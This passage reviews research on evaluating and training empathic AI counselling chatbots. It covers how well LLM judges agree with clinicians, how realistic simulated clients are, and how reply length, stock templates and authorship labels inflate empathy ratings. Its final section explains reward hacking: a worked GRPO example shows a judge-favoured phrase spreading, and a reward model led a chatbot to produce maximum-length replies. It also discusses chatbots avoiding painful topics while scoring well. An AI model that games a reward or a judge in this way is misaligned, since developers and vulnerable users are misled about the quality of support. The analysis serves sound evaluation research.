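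The judge preferred the other agent for exploration, and that agent does ask better questions. But it asks about guilt over the client's children, gets an answer about grandchildren, and later asks about the children again. The client may have both, or the client model may have made a mistake. A judge reading only the last question would miss this possible inconsistency.

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *EMPA*, name three faults that high scores for single turns can hide: drifting strategy, repetitive soothing and companionship that achieves nothing. Their system tracks how much the client still needs in three areas, which are understanding, comfort and help with taking action. It scores each stretch of conversation as:

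progress = size of the effect × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between what the supporter provides and what the client still needs. Suppose a client starts with a need of 3 for understanding, 4 for comfort and 0 for action. Two units of comfort score 2 × 4/5 = 1.6. Once the need for comfort is met, only the need for understanding is left, so another two units of comfort score 0.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system by changing which needs the client's profile put first while keeping 251 replies the same. The score fell in 72.5% of cases, although the median drop was small, so it depends on the client as well as the words. However, the profile states the client's needs, while a supporter talking to a real person has to work them out.

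MindEval also found that chatbots scored considerably lower in 40-turn conversations than in 20-turn ones, where the 12 it tested averaged between 2.16 and 3.83 out of 6. Some of the drop may come from the judge, which has more chances to find a fault in a longer transcript. But psychologists who read MindEval conversations also described faults that build up over several turns. One wrote that the chatbot kept patients "in their comfort zone", and another complaint was that it supplied all the solutions without first asking for the patient's ideas, which could foster dependency. A judge scoring single replies would miss this, because a single suggestion isn't a fault. *EmoHarbor* (2026) similarly found that the 20 models it tested with simulated users wrote empathetic replies but consistently failed to tailor support to the individual.

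### Four psychologists and one judge

To check the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pombal and colleagues had three chatbots each talk to 20 simulated clients. The judge and four psychologists scored the 60 conversations.

The researchers measured agreement in two ways. Kendall's tau is the share of all conversation pairs that two raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other measure uses only pairs of conversations with the same client and is the share that both raters put in the same order, where chance is about 50%. The averages below are calculated from the published figures for each pair of raters.

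| Raters compared | Kendall's tau | Average | Same order, same client | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two psychologists | 0.12 to 0.39 | 0.24 | 53% to 76% | 61% |
| Judge and one psychologist | 0.16 to 0.42 | 0.27 | 56% to 77% | 66% |

The judge agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another. Its average agreement was slightly higher, but the difference means little because one psychologist agreed poorly with everyone. Without that rater, the average tau is 0.34 among the psychologists and 0.31 between the judge and the psychologists.

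Pombal and colleagues call the judge's correlations strong by the standards of machine translation research, which seems generous. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.27 means that two raters order about 64 out of 100 pairs the same way. The check supports using the judge as one more rater on a panel, but gives no reason to trust either the judge or a lone psychologist on a single conversation.

GPT-5 Chat played the clients in this check, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 played them in the main benchmark. The choice of client model seems to matter only moderately. When GPT-5 played the clients, 57 of the 66 pairs of chatbots stayed in the same order. Changing the judge to GPT-5 preserved the order of 60 pairs, and changing it to Gemini 2.5 Pro preserved 57. However, GPT-5 as judge moved its own conversations up by an average of 1.6 places. A stable ranking can still be wrong if all the models miss the same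 problems.

### A match rate from fewer than 30 comparisons

Madani and Srihari report much higher agreement. Two PhD students compared 100 pairs of transcripts, and the judge agreed with them 86% of the time on exploration, 83% on insight and 85% on action, excluding ties.

Those percentages come from only 27 to 29 comparisons per stage, because the researchers combined the individual choices first. Each comparison is probably one annotator's overall view of which of two agents was better, since six agents make 15 pairs and two annotators would give 30 verdicts. If so, the match rate measures agreement on how the agents rank, not on the quality of a particular conversation. With so few comparisons, the observed 83% is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 92%.

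Before the choices were combined, the judge matched the annotators on 88% of choices about exploration, 74% about action and 73% about insight. The results for single skills vary even more:

| Skill | Match with annotators |
|---|---|
| Empathic understanding | 91% |
| Encouraging emotional expression | 86% |
| Gentle challenges and interpretations | 76% |
| Brainstorming and evaluating options | 72% |
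| Assessing readiness for insight | 58% |

The last skill depends on noticing from earlier turns whether the client is ready to hear an interpretation. A full transcript should make this possible, but the judge did little better than chance.

Many of the comparisons were probably easy too. Three of the six agents had Hill's guidelines in their instructions, so nine of the 15 pairs compared an agent that had the guidelines with one that didn't. The judge's rubric came from the same book as the guidelines, and recognising which agent followed the book is easier than deciding which of two good agents would help more. Madani and Srihari say the judge has human-level reliability, but they don't report how often the two annotators agreed with each other on the 100 pairs, and the claim can't be supported without that figure.

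### Telling good human sessions from bad ones

A judge checked only on simulated sessions might fail on human ones. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *TherapyGym*. Their judge uses the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, the session form described earlier, and they also use the judge's scores as a reward for training chatbots.

Huang and colleagues first checked the judge on simulated sessions of ten turns. Two practitioners trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), both co-authors of the paper, scored 116 sessions between them, with about a fifth scored by both. Over nine skills, the judge's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' scores, while the practitioners' average correlation with each other was 0.61. Huang and colleagues had dropped two of the form's 11 skills because the practitioners agreed too little on them. One was guided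 discovery, which means helping clients reach their own conclusions, so the 0.56 leaves out a skill close to analytical quality. The judge caught about 90% of safety failures, but its F1 of 0.55 suggests that more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

The team then ran the judge, without adjusting it, on 133 human counselling sessions from a dataset called AnnoMI. The dataset's creators had labelled 110 of them high quality and 23 low quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gave the high-quality sessions an average of 0.41 and the low-quality ones 0.13. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.93, meaning a randomly chosen high-quality session would outscore a randomly chosen low-quality one 93% of the time.

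This evidence is valuable because the sessions were human and the labels came from outside the team. It shows that the judge responds to more than the habits of language models. But the two groups were very far apart. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.93 would put the averages about two standard deviations apart. AnnoMI's transcripts come from videos that demonstrate motivational interviewing done well or badly, so some sessions are deliberately bad. A judge could pass this test and still be unable to separate two competent chatbots.

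Even the good sessions averaged only 0.16 for setting an agenda and 0.14 for homework, probably because the form describes cognitive therapy and these counsellors were using a different approach. A chatbot that follows another approach well could lose marks for the same reason.

### Clients who agree too easily

None of these checks on judges shows that the simulated clients behave like people. One of the MindEval psychologists wrote that the patient model "often felt too easy to work with", because it shared information quickly and accepted suggestions straight away. *PSI-Bench* (2026) warns that such clients can improve rapidly and so inflate the counsellor's scores.

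Tests of realism usually check whether a simulated client seems plausible. Pombal and colleagues compared their clients' messages with 432 written by psychologists playing the same roles, and found that their full instructions brought the text closest to the human messages. This comparison doesn't show how closely the text resembles what real patients write. *The Average Patient* (2026) similarly criticizes other benchmarks for checking whether a transcript looks plausible to a rater without comparing the answers with those of real respondents. LLM judges are a doubtful substitute for human raters. In *PatientAct* (2026), GPT-5.4 ranked client simulators differently from people, with correlations of only 0.09 to 0.29 on the qualities where the two agreed least.

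Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, built a simulated client that can resist the counsellor. Each client has a set of beliefs, such as "If I try to do something difficult, I will fail." After every counsellor reply, the client model checks whether the topic relates to one of these beliefs and whether the counsellor's approach confirms the client's fears. If both are true, the client is likely to become defensive or change the subject. Four CBT experts rated the fidelity and timing of the resistance, with averages from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5 depending on which model played the client.

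The team tested 19 counsellors with both resistant and cooperative clients. Four of the counsellors were general models, 11 were specialised counselling models, and four were versions of the team's own system, STREAMS. The table shows some of the results. The figures for cooperative clients are calculated from the published differences.

| Counsellor | Therapy skills, cooperative | Therapy skills, resistant | Client mood, cooperative | Client mood, resistant |
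|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.52 | 9.33 | 2.57 | 2.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 7.62 | 8.60 | 2.89 | 3.02 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 7.13 | 8.33 | 2.55 | 3.16 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.44 | 7.86 | 2.73 | 3.25 |
| CAMEL (specialised) | 6.20 | 4.70 | 2.88 | 3.03 |
| STREAMS-RG | 9.75 | 8.94 | 2.34 | 2.95 |

The four general models beat all 11 specialised ones on therapy skills with resistant clients, and GPT-5.4 came first overall. Oddly, all four scored higher with resistant clients than with cooperative ones. Qin and colleagues argue that the judge gave high scores for fluency and avoidance. When clients resisted, the general models turned to safe strategies, mainly explaining psychology and asking for information, and their clients stayed cooperative in more than 70% of turns.

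Avoidance can raise a client's mood score as well. Suppose a client has stopped opening letters from the bank. One counsellor asks what the client imagines is in them, and the client talks about fear and shame. Another explains how stress affects the body and suggests an evening walk. The client would probably score higher on a mood questionnaire after seeing the second counsellor, having spent 20 minutes not thinking about the letters. The score would be an accurate measure of mood, but the letters would still be unopened, and the client might be better off a month later after seeing the first counsellor.

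Qin and colleagues interpret the higher mood scores in their study this way, but their figures make the explanation less certain. Mood was higher with resistant clients for 16 of the 19 counsellors, including most of the specialised ones. For the specialised model MAGneT it was 1.00 higher, a larger difference than for any general model. The resistant clients may simply have kept painful subjects out of the conversation themselves. Mood also can't explain why GPT-5.4 came first, because its resistant clients had the lowest mood score of any counsellor's.

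The other evidence for avoidance is mixed. Resistance appeared in 26% of client turns with GPT-5.4, which the researchers read as a sign that it avoided conflict. But the figure was 23% for STREAMS-RL, which they praise for engaging with resistance. They also say that ratings by four CBT practitioners contradict the judge's rankings, but the practitioners rated only six systems, none of them a general model working alone. Among those six, the practitioners ranked STREAMS-RG first, and so did the judge on therapy skills. DeepSeek-v3.2 played the clients and judged the transcripts, and it was also one of the counsellors.

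Avoidance is still a plausible fault, since the MindEval psychologists independently complained of it in other chatbots. Clinicians would need to rate GPT-5.4's sessions with resistant clients, without knowing which model produced them, to settle whether avoidance explains these scores.

Simulated clients designed to test a particular counselling skill may also make evaluations more demanding. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) focuses on drawing out a smoker's own reasons to quit. Its clients separated stronger from weaker counsellors more clearly than clients based only on a profile did. The researchers caution that further studies are needed to show whether success with these clients predicts success with people.

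### What ordinary readers prefer

In their 2026 study of how people practise empathy, Kumar and colleagues had language models play people with troubles such as a lost job or a bereavement, while human participants tried to support them. An LLM judge scored each conversation on the six Lend an Ear items, adding the scores for the three good behaviours and subtracting those for the three faults, for a total between −12 and 12. It also ranked the conversations by comparing them in pairs.

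The team then recruited 150 members of the public to read 150 of these conversations. Each reader saw two conversations about the same trouble and chose the one that showed better empathic communication. Readers picked the conversation with the higher LLM score only 51% of the time when the scores were one point apart, but 73% at five points and 93% at ten.

To turn these choices into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each conversation a strength. If two conversations have strengths a and b, then:

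chance that readers prefer the first = a / (a + b)

The model finds the strengths that best fit all the choices. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.85 with the LLM's ranking from pairs and at 0.75 with its scores.

This is good evidence that the LLM judge and the public broadly agree about which everyday conversations are empathic. But the sample made high agreement easier to reach. Kumar and colleagues chose three conversations from every tenth of the LLM's ranking for each of the five troubles, so very good and very bad ones were well represented. The public's ranking also pools many people's choices, and when two conversations scored one point apart, the LLM's score barely predicted which one a reader would choose.

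The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the group's earlier finding that crowdworkers agreed poorly with experts, because the tasks were different. A reader can tell which of two conversations is kinder without being able to score how well each supporter paraphrased.

Lay readers and experts may also be looking for different things. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people receiving support judge generously and may feel heard if they simply notice an intention to comfort. A clinician also considers where the conversation is leading. In the example of the unopened letters, a lay reader might well prefer the counsellor who left the client calm, while a clinician might see that calm as a missed opportunity.

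The better standard depends on the purpose. In a four-minute chat after someone loses a job, feeling heard is much of what the person wants, so the public's preference is a sensible guide. That preference is not enough for a client in treatment, because some useful sessions are unpleasant. If clinicians and lay readers chose between the same pairs of therapy transcripts, researchers could see how often the two groups disagree and whose choices the LLM judge's match when they do.

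## How length, stock phrasing and authorship labels affect empathy ratings

Readers who don't know who wrote a support reply tend to rate language models' replies as more empathic than people's. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) review this research in *AI-Generated Empathy*. All 19 effect sizes they pooled favour the models, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen model reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

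The gap may be larger in medicine, where *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a meta-analysis, puts it at about 1.0. But in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients gave physicians and a chatbot the same median empathy score for replies to people with cancer, and the spread of scores slightly favoured the physicians.

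Some of the models' lead over people in empathy ratings may have little to do with better support. Their replies are often longer than people's and tend to follow one pattern, and either trait could raise a rating even if no developer had trained for it. The raters are also rarely the people who need help. As APS Observer's *Teaching* column explains, researchers usually collect replies to a written description of someone's problem and have outsiders score them.

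### The same text with a different label

Readers rate a text lower when they believe a machine wrote it. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated this effect from the effect of the text. They took 65 questions from a medical forum on Reddit, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 people read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers labelled each reply as written by a physician or by a chatbot, regardless of who had actually written it.

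| Actual writer | Label: physician | Label: chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

A reply's actual author changed its rating by about one point, compared with about 0.3 points for the authorship label. When both authors were labelled correctly, ChatGPT still scored higher, at 3.30 to 2.58.

The size of the label effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people but kept only those who passed three checks, one of which was to identify the stated author. That left 978 readers who saw the physician label and 476 who saw the chatbot label. If the researchers assigned the labels evenly, about 79% of the physician-label group passed, compared with only 38% of the chatbot-label group. The remaining readers in the two groups may therefore have differed in more than the label they saw.

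Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a weaker effect with advice to a friend facing a break-up. They used 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4, choosing those that earlier readers had found most human. In their first experiment, with 641 readers, the authorship label had no significant effect. In the second, with 500 readers, every page repeated the label beside an emoji. The AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5 and of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. It had no significant effect on ratings of cognitive empathy or of the writer's apparent motivation to engage.

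The wording of the emotional item probably matters here. Readers judged whether the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". Anyone who thinks a machine can't have emotions has a reason to give a low score regardless of the text, so the drop doesn't show that readers found the words less warm.

Suspecting that AI was involved can lower readers' empathy ratings, much as an AI label can. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed some of them to people. Readers rated the replies attributed to people as more empathic, but gave them lower ratings the more they suspected that the supposed writer had used AI to edit them.

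The label may matter more to people who receive a reply to their own problem. Festor and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which participants wrote about a difficult situation and rated a reply from Bing Chat or a person. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) reports that participants felt equally heard by both when the labels were accurate. The label removed the model's advantage in that study but only reduced it in Ruben and colleagues' study.

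Hiding who wrote each reply is the right choice for comparing texts, but chatbot users generally know they are talking to a chatbot, so blind ratings probably overstate how much empathy those users will perceive. Raters can also sometimes identify the author without a label. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared answers to questions about medication, evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers at least 98.6% of the time.

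### A common template

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues examined the language of the replies that readers like in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026). They defined ten tactics that a rater can find in a text: expressing emotion, empowering the person, validating feelings, giving information, paraphrasing, reappraising (suggesting another way to see the situation), self-disclosing, giving advice, offering help, and asking questions.

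In the first study, 27 people with a psychology background and three models replied to 101 Reddit posts. Human raters marked the tactics in each reply phrase by phrase. Separately, 500 readers rated the replies for empathy. The models averaged 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5, and the people averaged 3.71. The second study compared replies from three newer models with the top-voted Reddit comments on 1,000 other posts, and a language model marked the tactics.

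The researchers then treated each reply as a sequence of tactics and looked for patterns. The models usually began like this:

1. An expression of emotion (optional).
2. Any mix of paraphrasing and validation.
3. Another expression of emotion, or some encouragement (optional).
4. Any mix of advice, information and paraphrasing.

For example, this reply fits the pattern: "I'm sorry you're dreading the wedding. Anyone would be nervous about seeing an ex. Could you ask a friend to stay close?" The table shows the share of replies that fit the pattern.

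| Study | People | GPT-4 Turbo, then GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, then 3.3 | Qwen2.5, then Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| Second | 12% | 72% | 88% | 62% |

In the first study, this opening covered 50% to 60% of the sequence in the model replies that matched it. A longer version, which continues to alternate between support and advice, matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies but only 40% of the human replies. In the model replies that matched the longer version, it covered 85% to 92% of the sequence.

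The pattern is looser than "sympathy, then advice" because paraphrasing counts in both halves. A reply can match the pattern by validating a feeling and then paraphrasing the problem, without offering any advice or information. In the second study, 55% of Llama 3.3's replies contained advice and 20% contained information, so at most about 74% contained either. But 88% matched the pattern, so at least 13% matched without containing advice or information. This hardly affects the first study, where 89% to 99% of each model's replies contained advice.

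The comparison with people was also uneven. Gueorguieva and colleagues developed the pattern partly from regularities they had noticed in the models' replies. They told the models to act as peer supporters and write 100 to 150 words, but told the human writers to respond as a close friend, with no word limit. The Reddit commenters had no instructions, and 68% of them shared something about themselves, a tactic the pattern leaves out. The models' consistency is still striking, but it was measured with one short prompt, and a different prompt might change it.

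### Whether the template explains the ratings

The two studies show that the template is common, and the first also shows that readers like the models' replies, but neither shows that readers like them because of the template. Gueorguieva and colleagues call their work "descriptive, rather than prescriptive" and don't report whether replies that matched the template scored higher than those that didn't.

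Data from their first study would allow a simple check. About 39% of the human replies didn't match the template, and readers rated those too. If the human replies that matched scored no higher than the rest, the template would be a poor explanation for the models' lead. Researchers could go further with an experiment that rewrites replies to break the template while keeping their content.

There is no direct evidence of harm either. The researchers suggest that a fixed formula may ignore differences between situations and could contribute to sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong), but they measured neither effect.

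A good formula may also help people. Condolence letters follow one, and people still keep them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton compares model replies to the average of many people's guesses. That average is often better than most of the individual guesses because the errors cancel out. The article also notes that these replies resemble what counselling courses teach. That may be why the writers with a psychology background matched the pattern far more often than the Reddit commenters, although Gueorguieva and colleagues can't rule out that a few of them used AI.

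Someone who talks to the same chatbot every night could tire of its formulaic replies. The ratings can't show this, because each reader saw only four to eight replies, written by a mix of people and models.

The main concern for scoring is that replies can earn marks by following the template without showing much understanding, as stock phrases did with the EPITOME classifier. If every system opens with the same validation, empathy scores are also little help in telling which one understood the person.

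### Few questions

The models in the first template study rarely asked questions. Questions appeared in 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 11% of Llama 3.1's and 1% of Qwen2.5's. However, *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots answering health queries often asked follow-up questions, and nearly always gave an answer as well. Physicians' first replies were often just a series of questions.

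A scheme that rewards questions could therefore rank the same replies differently. Suppose someone writes, "My best friend moves abroad in June and I keep picking fights with her." One reply follows the template: "I'm so sorry. It sounds like losing her hurts already, and that's completely understandable. Maybe plan one last trip together." Another includes a question: "It sounds like losing her hurts already. Do the fights start when she talks about the move?"

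Under EPITOME, each reply would probably score 4 out of 6. Both name a feeling, and the first gains 2 points for stating concern while the second gains 2 for asking a question. Under Lend an Ear, the second reply's question earns a 5 for encouraging the person to say more, while the first reply's suggested trip counts as unsolicited advice. With plausible scores on the other items, the second reply would get about 4.5 overall and the first about 3.8. On MentalBench's guidance item, the first would score higher because the second offers no suggestions.

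Readers who give a single overall empathy score have to decide for themselves how much credit a reply gets for asking a question. Ruben and colleagues' study can't show how they would decide, because it left out exchanges in which the reply asked for more information.

### Long replies and short ones

In the best-known comparison of physicians and a chatbot, the two sets of replies differed greatly in length. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions and physicians' replies from Reddit and had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answer the same questions. Three health professionals compared each pair of replies without knowing who wrote which. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of evaluations and rated its empathy at 3.65 out of 5 on average, against 2.15 for the physicians. Ruben and colleagues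 later reused some of these replies.

The physicians' replies averaged 52 words, and ChatGPT's averaged 211. In one case, a person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician's 29-word reply begins "Sounds like you will be fine" and gives a number for poison control. ChatGPT's begins with sympathy, then explains how to rinse the eye and when to get help. The evaluators gave the physician 2.33 for empathy and ChatGPT 4.67. The replies differ in both length and expressed concern, so the scores can't show how much each affected the ratings.

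Ayers and colleagues checked whether longer replies helped the physicians:

| Physicians' replies included | Evaluations preferring ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| All | 78.6% |
| Longer than the median | 71.4% |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% |

ChatGPT's lead shrank but didn't disappear when the comparison used only the longest quarter of the physicians' replies. The two sides still differed in length, because that quarter starts at about 62 words, while the middle half of ChatGPT's replies ran from 168 to 245. Physicians who wrote more may also have taken more care in other ways. A July 2026 Quartz article attributes ChatGPT's advantage outright to length, but these figures don't establish that.

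In Ruben and colleagues' study, trained assistants coded the replies for features that might explain the ratings. The largest difference was that physicians' replies seemed more hurried, averaging 2.42 out of 3 against 1.11 for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's replies also contained more validation (1.81 against 1.19). Short replies may get lower empathy ratings because they make the writer seem rushed, but the assistants could have judged replies hurried because they were short.

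Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, tested length more directly, though they measured satisfaction, not empathy. Clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and the AI's 1,471. Satisfaction was higher for longer clinician replies (a standardised coefficient of 0.23), but the link was weaker and not significant for AI replies (0.10). The difference between the coefficients is small enough to be chance, but it could also mean that length stops helping once a reply is long enough.

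Patients can also find a reply too long and still rate it as more empathic. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, which used questions about weight-loss surgery, patients rated length on a scale where 3 was ideal. Physicians' replies averaged 2.4 (too short) and the model's averaged 3.4 (slightly too long). For empathy, physicians' replies averaged 3.2 and the model's averaged 4.1.

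The first template study provides the best evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. The human writers averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo and well above Llama 3.1 (147) and Qwen2.5 (166), yet all three models' empathy ratings were 0.43 to 0.49 points higher. Gueorguieva and colleagues didn't match individual replies for length, but extra words can't explain why Llama and Qwen got higher ratings than the human writers.

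Length also doesn't guarantee a high score for content. In the comparison of answers about medication, the physicians outperformed ChatGPT even though their answers had a median length of 77 words, compared with 186 for ChatGPT's.

### Therapists and lay readers

Professional training doesn't seem to remove the preference for model replies. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, paired therapists' answers to 90 questions from the CounselChat forum with answers from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Each of 150 lay users and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers to three questions. Both groups rated the models' answers higher for clarity, support, respect, answering the question and overall liking. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable.

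The evidence is stronger for the lay users. All 15 of their comparisons passed a strict correction for multiple tests, but only three of the therapists' 18 did, all of them for Gemini. The therapists' preference may have been just as strong, because they judged about 69 pairs of answers and the lay users about 450, and the same preference produces much weaker statistical evidence in a smaller sample. Wang and colleagues' tables of tests give significance levels but not the size of the gaps, which is needed to compare the two groups.

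Length also complicates this comparison. Across all the questions, a randomly chosen answer from ChatGPT or Llama is longer than a randomly chosen therapist's answer about 98% of the time, and one from Gemini about 83% of the time. Among lay users who had never had therapy, Gemini also had a smaller lead over the therapists than ChatGPT did. This fits a length effect, but the models differ in many other ways. Readers found the models' answers clearer, even though the therapists' answers scored as easier to read on a standard readability formula.

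Readers correctly identified both writers for about 45% to 60% of questions, compared with 16% expected by chance. Guessing correctly had no significant effect on the lay users' ratings, so recognizing AI text probably doesn't explain their preference.

Despite the higher ratings, about three-quarters of the lay users would still rather take a mental health question to a human therapist. Only 4% of the therapists were at least somewhat likely to recommend a language model for the kind of advice given in therapy, and 70% were extremely unlikely to.

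### What a fair comparison would hold constant

People and models should get the same message, role and instructions. The physicians on Reddit were volunteers answering medical questions, and they presumably didn't know that anyone would score their empathy. A model prompted to be empathic has an advantage over them.

Length is harder to control. Cutting every reply to 50 words could remove the sentence that shows understanding, and padding a physician's reply would add sentences the physician saw no need for. Subtracting points for length, as some developers do in training, also penalises useful detail. A better approach would be to collect replies of about 60 and about 200 words from both people and models. If the models' lead nearly vanished when both wrote 200 words, length would be a good explanation for the lead. A service choosing a chatbot would still need ratings of replies at their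 natural length, since its users will read them at that length.

Researchers could control for stock phrases by giving both replies the same warm opening and closing, as in Jisun's 16 pairs.

Studies should vary the stated author independently of the real one, and the analysis should include readers who forget or disbelieve the label. Where possible, the readers should be the people who wrote the messages being answered, because they can tell whether a paraphrase is right.

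## What happens when models are trained to raise the score

An empathy score can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to write more replies like those that scored well. The scorer's mistakes are then more harmful than when scores are only reported, because the model learns to write the kinds of reply that the scorer overrates.

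### From a score to a reward

One round of training usually works like this:

1. The model writes several different replies to the same message.
2. A judge, classifier or simulated user scores each reply. This score is the reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It changes the model's internal numbers so that above-average replies become slightly more likely and below-average ones slightly less likely.

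A common algorithm, GRPO, makes the comparison in step 3 with this formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

When replies are equally good, dividing by the standard deviation can make a small error by the judge count as much in training as a real difference in quality. Suppose three of four equally good replies score 0.80, and the fourth scores 0.84 because the judge gives higher scores to replies containing the phrase "your feelings are completely valid". The average is 0.81 and the standard deviation 0.017, so the fourth reply's advantage is 1.73. Its advantage would also be 1.73 if it had scored 0.80 and the other three had been poor replies scoring 0.40.

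Small increases compound over repeated rounds of training. If each round raised the odds of the phrase appearing by 10%, a phrase that started in 1% of replies would be in 54% of them after 50 rounds and 99% after 100. Real training is less regular, and developers often slow the process by adding a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but the phrase still becomes more common. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises without any improvement in the quality it stands for. It requires no intent and no information about how the judge works.

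### Three ways to build the reward

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on a simulated user who has a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the model playing this user reasons about how the reply would make the person feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and writes the person's next message. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

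In the best run, the average final score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. Each change in the simulated user's emotion follows from explicit reasoning steps, which is why Wang and colleagues call the reward verifiable. But those steps are a language model's guesses about an imaginary person, and nobody can check them the way a computer checks a sum. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing. The reward also depends only on the user's mood at the end of the conversation, so in the earlier example of the unopened bank letters, it would probably be higher for the counsellor who suggested an evening walk.

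*Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with a reward that gives equal weight to three scores. The model writes its understanding of the user, its reasoning and an emotion label before it writes the reply. One score is for keeping to this format, and another is for choosing the reference label. The third comes from a judge model, Qwen3-8B, which rates the reply for relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with a persona, and safety.

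A program can check the first two parts exactly, which limits the effect of the judge's errors. But a model can earn two-thirds of the reward from those parts even if its reply is useless. The label is also less objective than it looks. In one of the paper's examples, the reference emotion is "caring", and the researchers praise their model for answering "faithful", even though that answer would have earned nothing.

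Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, use three judge scores, each from 0 to 1. Resonation is how well the model's private analysis grasps what the person feels and why. Expression is how well the reply conveys that understanding, and reception is how supported the person would probably feel. The scores are combined with a harmonic mean:

empathy reward = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

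Suppose a reply scores 0.9 for expression, 0.9 for reception and 0.2 for resonation. Its ordinary average is 0.67, while its harmonic mean is 3 / (1.11 + 1.11 + 5) = 0.42. Increasing resonation from 0.2 to 0.3 would raise the harmonic mean to 0.54, but increasing expression from 0.9 to 1.0 would add less than 0.01. Either change would add 0.03 to the ordinary average. Training on the harmonic mean therefore gives a model little reward for making a warm reply warmer while its analysis is poor.

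A fourth score, from the viewpoint of a bystander, covers clarity, accuracy, repetition and flattery:

total reward = empathy reward + 0.5 × (bystander score − 1)

If the bystander score were 0.6, the reply above would lose 0.2, leaving 0.22. Replies longer than 768 tokens also lose a little for each extra token.

One low score reduces a harmonic mean more than an ordinary average, but using the harmonic mean doesn't help if all three scores are wrong together. This could happen because GPT-4o-mini assigns all three. For example, it could give 0.9 on each to the earlier reply that blamed self-doubt for someone's tears after a promotion, and the harmonic mean would be 0.9.

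### When the reward rises and the replies get worse

The most detailed evidence of reward hacking comes from *Echo-N1* (2025), in which Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained a companion chatbot. Their empathy judge infers what a particular user would want and then picks the better of two replies. For comparison, they trained WorldPM, a reward model that outputs a number without reasoning, on the same preferences. The table shows how often each evaluator picked the right reply. The replies in the new data came from a model that was not used to create the training data.

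| Evaluator | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Echo-N1's judge | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| WorldPM | 98.0% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 92.0% |

The judge's drop of 24 points suggests that it had partly learned patterns specific to its training data. The comparison with WorldPM is a little unfair to the judge, which had to choose correctly with the replies in both orders. Even so, based on the results in this table, WorldPM is the better choice of reward.

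WorldPM failed badly when used to train the chatbot. Within a few steps, the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum length, and the reward rose with them. The preferred replies in WorldPM's training data had usually been the longer ones, so it had learned to give longer replies higher scores. With the team's own judge, the reward rose steadily and replies did not grow sharply longer.

A second reward, for sounding human, showed the same problem. One version of its judge read only the reply, and another also read the conversation. The reply-only version scored slightly higher on the ordinary test (90.8% against 89.5%) and much higher on a set of deliberately difficult cases (90.6% against 31.3%). However, training with it as the reward produced natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation, and Zhang and colleagues judged only the version that also read the conversation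 usable.

An evaluator's accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to how well its scores will work in training, because the test replies are fixed. During training, the model keeps generating new replies and shifts towards whatever kinds the evaluator overrates, including kinds that were too rare in the test set to have much effect on measured accuracy.

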